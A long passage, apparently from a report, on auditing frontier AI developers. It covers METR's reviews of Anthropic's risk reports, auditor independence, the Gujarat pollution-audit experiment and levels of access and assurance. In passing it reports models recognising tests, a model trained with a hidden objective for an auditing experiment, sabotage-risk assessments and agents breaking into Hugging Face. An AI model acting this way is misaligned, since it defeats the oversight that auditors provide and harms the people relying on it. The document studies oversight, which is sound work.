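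McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. Its summary checklist has no item for listing evaluations that the developer ran but left out of the report, so a developer could satisfy every item for each test it published and still omit a test with unfavourable results. McCaslin and colleagues cite research that found companies testing several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and they warn that similar practices could spread to safety testing.

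*Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a proposal from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, calls for public reports to describe the research design of each evaluation at a high level and to include one example question from each benchmark, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. Under the proposal, if a benchmark is already public, the developer should report its methods in full.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, surveyed the biological-risk tests in developers' model cards. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI found that only these benchmarks had clearly interpretable results, because example questions were usually available. For the other tests, the cards gave too little information for readers to interpret the results. A developer can therefore look more transparent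 by relying on benchmarks, even though a hands-on test with people may reveal more about the danger.

A criterion can also change between reports. Anthropic keeps a dated log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates the disputed revision of its novel-weapons threshold to May 26, 2026. Readers can use the log to check which threshold applied when Anthropic judged a particular model, but not whether the company had already seen that model's results when it made the change. In medicine, trial registration can settle this kind of question because researchers record the criterion before they have any data.

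### Why scorecards do not check the truth

Public scorecards compare developers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers launched in 2023, scores companies on how many items they disclose from a list covering how they build, test and distribute their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies' safety practices using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

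Scorecards give companies a reason to disclose more, and they help readers notice what a company has left out. But scorers award points for disclosure without verifying that it is true. A developer that reports running a test 100 times earns the point even if it ran the test only 10 times, because the scorer does not see the logs. Expert graders can judge whether a company's published reasoning is sound, but they too start from what the company chooses to reveal. A company that writes fluently about weak tests may even rank above one that runs strong tests but describes them badly.

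### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer who sees unpublished material can check more of a safety report than the public can. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it assesses Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read drafts with and without redactions, so it could see what would be withheld from the public, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

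METR next reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR (2026) also reviewed a revised draft dated March 3 and expected Anthropic to make similar changes to the public version.

The third review produced a sharper dispute. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the models, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that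 none of the participants believed the model met this threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the responses behind that sentence. Five of the 16 people did not at first choose the lowest-risk answer, as Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had changed their views. But it told METR privately that one of them had never directly answered the question. The accurate result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

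The wording of the options was a bigger problem. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a participant who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same option as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 answers had been that option, they would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting participants enter any percentage.

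METR also thought that the survey's design might have led staff to understate what the model could do. Anthropic stated in the title and opening lines that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and in one table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, which could correct overestimates of risk but not underestimates. METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

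METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR said AI could speed up progress dramatically before that point, for instance if it ran every experiment while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report (METR, 2026). Saying only that an outside reviewer "agreed with the conclusion" would leave out most of what the review found.

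The clearest change was to one sentence. METR expected Anthropic to make the missing answer clear, so it dropped the objection in a second version of its review. Its criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument stayed in both versions, because rewording the report could not fix a survey that had already ended. METR began work on March 6 and published on May 8, and its findings did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

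METR did not examine the report's chapters on chemical and biological weapons. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 one. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings. It says it publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. A developer can report an outside evaluator's work selectively too, if no one else summarises it.

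The August report also contains a review by an AI model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for the review. The model can read far more material than a small outside team, but Anthropic built it and chose what it would see, so its review is still a first-party check. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

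### Whether transparency could replace audits

Developers keep some things private that they could safely release, and releasing them would leave auditors with less to do. If developers published every test plan, log and result, anyone could look for errors, and auditors might seem unnecessary. The survey of 16 staff partly supports this view. Anthropic could have published the questions and anonymous answers at little apparent risk, and outside readers would then have spotted the 50% option without METR's help.

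Brundage and colleagues reply that developers have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details confidential. Full logs from testing a model on biological weapons could teach a reader how to make one, and details of the model's safeguards could help someone get past them. As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. This makes the public report more credible only because the independent body has checked the omitted details.

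Brundage and colleagues also argue that safety evidence takes expert judgement to interpret. The antidepressant studies support this. For their second study, Turner and colleagues took the FDA's reviews from its public website, where any doctor could have found the negative trials. Doctors usually read the journals instead, and it took specialists to match each trial to its article and notice that one article's statistical method had been changed. An AI developer that published millions of lines of test logs would likewise need skilled readers with the time to go through them.

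Readers also can't tell from a published report whether it includes all the results. To find out, someone has to compare it with records that the developer did not select, such as the computing logs that show which tests it ran. Turner's group could make that comparison because drug companies have to send the FDA their plans before a trial begins.

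## What makes an auditor independent

Someone who compares a developer's report with its records helps the public only if they will publish what they find. People who call an auditor "independent" usually mean that it will, but the word runs five questions together:

- Who pays the auditor?
- Who chooses it?
- Who sets the scope, meaning the questions it may ask and the methods it may use?
- Who controls publication?
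- Where have its staff worked, and where will they work next?

An auditor can be independent in some ways but not others. For example, METR was not paid for its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could edit the summary.

An auditor's independence also depends on the scope of its work, which is easy to overlook. An auditor free to publish everything it finds will still miss an omitted result if the developer lets it rerun only the published tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected.

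An auditor's staff can have conflicts of interest whatever the terms of their employer's contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors might hold shares in a company they assess or later take a job there.

### Enron and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen audited the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, and also sold it consulting services worth millions of dollars, so it risked losing more than an audit fee if it angered Enron's managers. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

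Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and puts auditors of public companies under an oversight body. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it. Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way.

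Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and under the "issuer pays" model, the borrower pays the agency for the grade. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

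Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that suggest the payments affected the grades. One examined a single agency's ratings of securities built from pools of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business side, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared the grades given to the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The grades differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which a difference in methods alone would probably not explain.

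### The auditor's incentive

In an invented example, an auditor discovers that a client has broken a rule. If the auditor reports this, it has a 50% chance of losing the client, whose future business is worth 10. Concealing the violation saves it 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average. The concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the penalty would be 20, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 20 = 2. An auditor that cares only about money will conceal the violation, for an expected gain of 3.

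Suppose a second team repeats some of the auditor's measurements, raising the chance of discovery to 30%. The expected loss from concealment is then 0.3 × 20 = 6, while the saving is still only 5, so honesty is the better choice. This holds whenever the chance of discovery is above 25%.

More generally, concealment pays when

(chance of losing the client) × (client's worth) > (chance of discovery) × (penalty)

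A reform can change any of the four terms: the chance of losing the client, the client's worth to the auditor, the chance of discovery, and the penalty. If a third party assigns the auditor and the client cannot drop it, the chance of losing the client falls to zero, and even a 10% chance of discovery is enough to deter concealment. If the client can leave and the chance of discovery stays at 10%, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. Consulting work makes concealment more attractive. If it doubles the client's worth to 20, concealment saves the auditor 10, and the repeat checks are no longer enough to make honesty the better choice.

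### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and her colleagues tested several of these changes together in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 many highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions in three seasons each year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The High Court that ordered the scheme tried to keep auditors honest by requiring recertification every two years, letting the regulator strike them off for false reports, and barring audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

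The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants under the ordinary system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

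- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

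Late in the second year the colleges also took readings at plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% of them over it. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where 19% of the colleges' readings fell. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

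Under the new rules, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors still shaded their results. They put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under the old and new rules at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

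The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

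Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because accurate reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for readings up to 1.5 times the limit.

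The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked, and auditors known to be lenient would still attract clients if plants could choose.

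The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception, since it began a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus started, which suggests it had an effect of its own. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

The experiment also did not address two of the five questions. Regulations already specified what auditors had to measure, and auditors already sent their reports to the regulator. An AI evaluator may have to negotiate with the developer over what it measures and who receives its reports.

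### Who pays AI evaluators

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies fund AI evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR relies on philanthropy, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

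METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. Beth Barnes of METR wrote earlier, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that it was open to donations from most such employees as long as they supplied less than half of its funding.

METR also refuses payment for its risk assessments, so OpenAI did not pay for METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But METR accepts free access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer could punish METR by withdrawing that access.

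Donors may have interests too. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good. It describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before he co-founded the evaluator Guidelight.

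Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the charities that supported the groups inspecting those companies. His argument is about structure and public trust, and he does not show that any of these ties changed a finding. It is also unclear in which direction the ties would bias findings. A donor with shares in an AI company gains from reassuring reports, while a donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe may welcome alarming ones. Having many funders with different interests would be safer than having a few with the same interest.

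### An evaluator that needs to be let back in

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues note that because developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, evaluators may be tempted to soften their conclusions to keep access to future models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to watching what they say so that companies will invite them back.

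The earlier calculation still applies if an evaluator depends on access instead of fees. Suppose continued access to a developer is worth 10 to the evaluator because its donors want it to study unreleased models. If a harsh report carries a 50% chance of exclusion, softening the report saves an expected 5, as it did for the paid auditor. The chance of being caught may be lower than in Gujarat, since few other outsiders see the same evidence.

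But the chance of exclusion may be lower as well, because a company that shuts out a well-known evaluator after a critical report makes people wonder why. If the chance is 10%, softening the report avoids an expected loss of only 1, and a 10% chance of a penalty of 20 is enough to deter it. A proven cover-up could hurt a group like METR far more than that penalty, since its reputation is most of what it has to offer donors. Even if excluded, METR can continue to test models that are on sale.

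METR's record gives some support to this more hopeful view. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey in detail while Anthropic held a veto over the review, and Anthropic has since given it more access. However, METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, so readers cannot tell whether it would have published the opposite conclusion.

SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A month later, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, waived its right to block the team's assessments. The waiver changes who controls publication, but an evaluator that is free to publish may still worry about whether the developer will invite it back.

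A developer could reduce the worry by promising in advance to admit an evaluator for a fixed period, whatever it reports. It could also admit several evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to give multiple groups the same access as their own safety staff. Like the colleges in Gujarat, a second group could notice if the first had softened a finding, if both examined some of the same evidence.

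Evaluators depend on the developer's staff for information, and those staff can come under pressure too. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

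### Pooled funds, assignment and cooling-off periods

Several proposals would stop developers from paying their evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a common fund to which each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large listed American firm. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute to such a fund too, and Anthropic has endorsed the general idea.

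When a fund chooses the assessor, developers cannot reward leniency as the Gujarat plants could. But a developer could still contribute its share and refuse access to an assessor it disliked. The fund's own independence also matters. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and an independent nonprofit run the fund. If contributions remained voluntary, the developers could together withhold money from a fund that kept sending them strict assessors. The Gujarat results also came from a package that included repeat checks, so they do not show that pooled payment would work without those checks.

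Brundage and colleagues also consider audits paid for by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy. An insurer that must pay for accidents has good reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk, but only for the losses it covers, and a catastrophe could exceed any policy. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend one model, but they wanted to see progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

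Rotation also has a drawback. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be better to assign an auditor for more than a year when it needs a long time to learn a client's books. The same probably holds for an evaluator that has to understand a developer's training methods and internal systems.

Other rules deal with the interests of individual staff. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods that stop people from auditing a company they have recently left or joining one they have recently audited. They also propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They say that lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that other team members should disclose any they hold. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

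Audit firms can also become too dependent on one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, because an auditor that specialises in frontier developers has few possible clients.

### Auditors from the companies they audit

Strict independence rules for staff may exclude most of the people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and note that many experts hold shares in the developers. Developers also pay more, and Barnes says in her forum post that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. Even an impartial auditor may miss a flaw in a safety argument if they have never worked on a frontier model.

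A past job at the company matters less to an auditor's independence than a present or future interest in it. A former employee who has sold their shares and doesn't plan to return has useful knowledge and little to gain from being lenient. An outsider who hopes to work there has a reason to please the company. Former employees cannot always sell their shares at short notice, however, because many AI companies are not publicly traded.

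Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, under a lead auditor with no stake in the company. They acknowledge that the lead could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Much of the work needs no experience of building AI. An accountant or a security tester could check whether a developer switched on the safeguards it described, though judging its case for "low" misalignment risk takes deeper knowledge of the models.

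The Gujarat experiment is encouraging because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed. But those auditors had misreported mostly for commercial reasons. Friendship and shared assumptions can bias people who have no money at stake, and new payment rules would not remove those influences. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards for financial auditors.

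A second evaluator is a weaker safeguard against this kind of bias if its staff and donors come from the same circle as the first evaluator's. The colleges that repeated the readings in Gujarat had a different kind of licence from the auditors they checked. They could not audit any of the plants in the study, so they had no need to please those plants to win future work.

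## What an auditor must see, and how sure the conclusion can be

Even an independent auditor can check only what it has access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. With *black-box* access, auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access covers the whole model, including its weights and its *activations* (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and lets auditors *fine-tune* it (train it further). *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model. An auditor with white-box access may still lack this information, since the weights of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, would not show which evaluations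 Anthropic had run.

### What each kind of access can check

Outside, or black-box, access is most useful for checking test results. An auditor could rerun Anthropic's containment test on Opus 5.5 if Anthropic supplied the same version and settings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the system. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That claim is hard to defend now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

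An auditor with only outside, or black-box, access can learn little about a developer's practices and nothing about whether its reports are complete. Casper and colleagues note that such an auditor cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. If a system refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the question, and so can't confirm that both safeguards work.

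Access to a model's inner workings makes test results more convincing, especially a finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability. An auditor can fine-tune the model to see whether extra training brings out an ability that prompting did not reveal. The auditor can also search much more efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Activations may contain signs that the model recognises it is being tested, which matters when judging whether it is misaligned.

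When Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known voluntary outside audits had been black-box, with little documentation beyond model cards. Their argument rested on a survey of techniques and what each one requires. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published a more direct comparison, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. One failure by one team is weak evidence, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

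Training records include the list of training runs, saved versions of the model, the training data, and logs of tests and incidents. An auditor can compare the tests in the logs with those in the system card to check whether the card reports all of them. The records also help an auditor check claims about the developer's practices, such as whether it kept test questions out of the training data.

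Internal documents help an auditor check completeness, practices and overall judgements. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found more detail in the private version of the same report. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. The public sentence was consistent with the estimate but left out most of the doubt.

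However, a document is still the developer's own account. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could check the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, but had no other source for checking the evidence itself.

Staff interviews are most useful for checking claims about practices, because a written release procedure does not show whether anyone follows it under deadline. Staff can also mention an experiment that no document records, or disagree with the company's overall judgement. But they can misremember, and they may stay quiet for fear of being fired, so an auditor needs records to check what they say.

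In the autumn of 2026, METR used several kinds of access to study how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could not have learned this by querying Claude alone.

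The access also affected METR's conclusions about the August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Four levels of assurance

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues differ in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to take on trust.

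| Level | Duration | Main access | Taken on trust | What the auditor could conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | The tests found no glaring problem in this system | Feasible now |
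| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of inner workings; samples of training and test logs; internal documents; staff interviews | Unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release rules in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very difficult; perhaps early 2027 |
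| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Not feasible; perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels.

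At the higher levels, auditors examine the company as a whole, because a developer runs many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor who correctly finds the flagship model well controlled may have missed a riskier one used internally.

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. In a limited engagement, usually called a review, the accountant mainly asks questions and looks for figures that don't fit, then reports having found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests the underlying records and states positively that the accounts are fair in all material respects. The sample conclusions in Brundage and colleagues follow the same pattern. At AAL-1 the auditor "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, while at AAL-2 it "independently reproduced" the company's evaluations.

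Brundage and colleagues equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2, which overstates what AAL-2 provides. A financial auditor who gives reasonable assurance has to look for material misstatements caused by fraud as well as error, though auditors miss some frauds. At AAL-2, the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. Financial auditors can also ask a client's bank to confirm the balance instead of relying on the client's copy of the statement, and AI auditors mostly lack this kind of outside help.

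### Why sampling needs a complete record

An invented example shows how useful the bank's letter is. A developer has a list of 100 training runs, five of which had undisclosed incidents. An auditor picks 20 runs at random and examines each closely enough to notice any incident.

The auditor misses all five runs only if they are all among the 80 it doesn't examine. The chance that the first is among those 80 is 80/100, the chance for the second is then 79/99, and so on.

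(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

The auditor has about a 68% chance of finding at least one incident, and would have to examine 37 runs to raise that to 90%.

All of this assumes the five runs are on the list. If the developer removed two of them, the auditor would be sampling from 98 runs with three incidents, and its chance would fall to about 50%. If the developer removed all five, the chance would be zero, even if the auditor examined every remaining run.

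The auditor therefore needs a second record that the developer's safety team did not compile, such as the log of the software that assigns jobs to computer chips. If that log contains 105 training runs and the list contains 100, the auditor can ask about the five unlisted runs. A cloud provider's bills would be even better, because the developer cannot edit the provider's copy. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditing standards already allow.

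### Nuclear inspections and Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, and have to consider that the government they are checking may be lying. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that none of it goes into weapons.

The system relies mainly on bookkeeping. For each site, inspectors start from the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with the closing stock. The two should match, apart from measurement error. Inspectors weigh and sample the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to keep track of it between visits.

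Two definitions make the task manageable. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. *Timely detection* means noticing a loss before anyone could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA aims to do this within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

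The bookkeeping is weakest at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. This is one reason inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the routine inspections did not cover. The inspectors' conclusion about the declared material had been sound, but Iraq had not declared much of its programme.

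The IAEA responded by looking for what states had not declared. The Additional Protocol, an agreement it introduced in 1997, requires a state to report much more, including its uranium mines and its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and to admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth to pick up traces of enriched uranium. The agency also compares declarations with satellite images and information from other governments.

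The IAEA words its conclusions to match its access. For a state with the Additional Protocol in force, it can conclude, after enough checking, that *all* nuclear material remains in peaceful use. For a state with only the older kind of comprehensive agreement, its conclusion covers only *declared* material. AI auditors could make the same distinction, because "the evaluations that the developer disclosed support its rating" is a much weaker finding than "all the evaluations that the developer ran support its rating".

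### What could play the part of fissile material

Computing power is the most likely candidate. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of expensive, specialised chips, which use enough electricity to be hard to hide. Auditors can count the chips and the hours each one runs, much as inspectors weigh plutonium. Brundage and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described.

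In an invented example, a developer has 100,000 chips, which could supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its list of jobs accounts for 68 million and its repair and idle logs for another 3 million, so 1 million are missing. An auditor would want the developer to explain the missing hours, which are about 1.4% of the total but equal nearly 1,400 chips running all month, enough for a substantial amount of secret training.

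A safety evaluation that used 500 chip-hours would be too small to detect within that gap. Compute accounting could therefore support a claim that the developer has no large undisclosed model, but it is far too coarse to show that a system card includes every test. Auditors would need something closer to the US drug regulator's files for that, such as test plans the developer must submit before testing, or a log of every query to an unreleased model.

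Computing power also differs from plutonium in ways that weaken the comparison. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so any "significant quantity" of chip-hours would need frequent revision. And a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stock-take would show nothing missing.

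Auditors cannot yet do this accounting well. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors will probably have to take claims about computing on trust at lower assurance levels. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists proof of the computing used in training as a direction for future research.

One idea from the workshop is to put power sensors in data centres. They give a noisy, coarse picture of what the chips are doing, which reduces the risk of leaking secrets. A state that controls the data centre would find these readings harder to fake than a report from the chips, because the sensors are outside the computers. Power readings could serve as the second record in the sampling example, at least for large runs.

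### Proof of which model answered

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower problem of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. An auditor needs such proof because a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and sell another.

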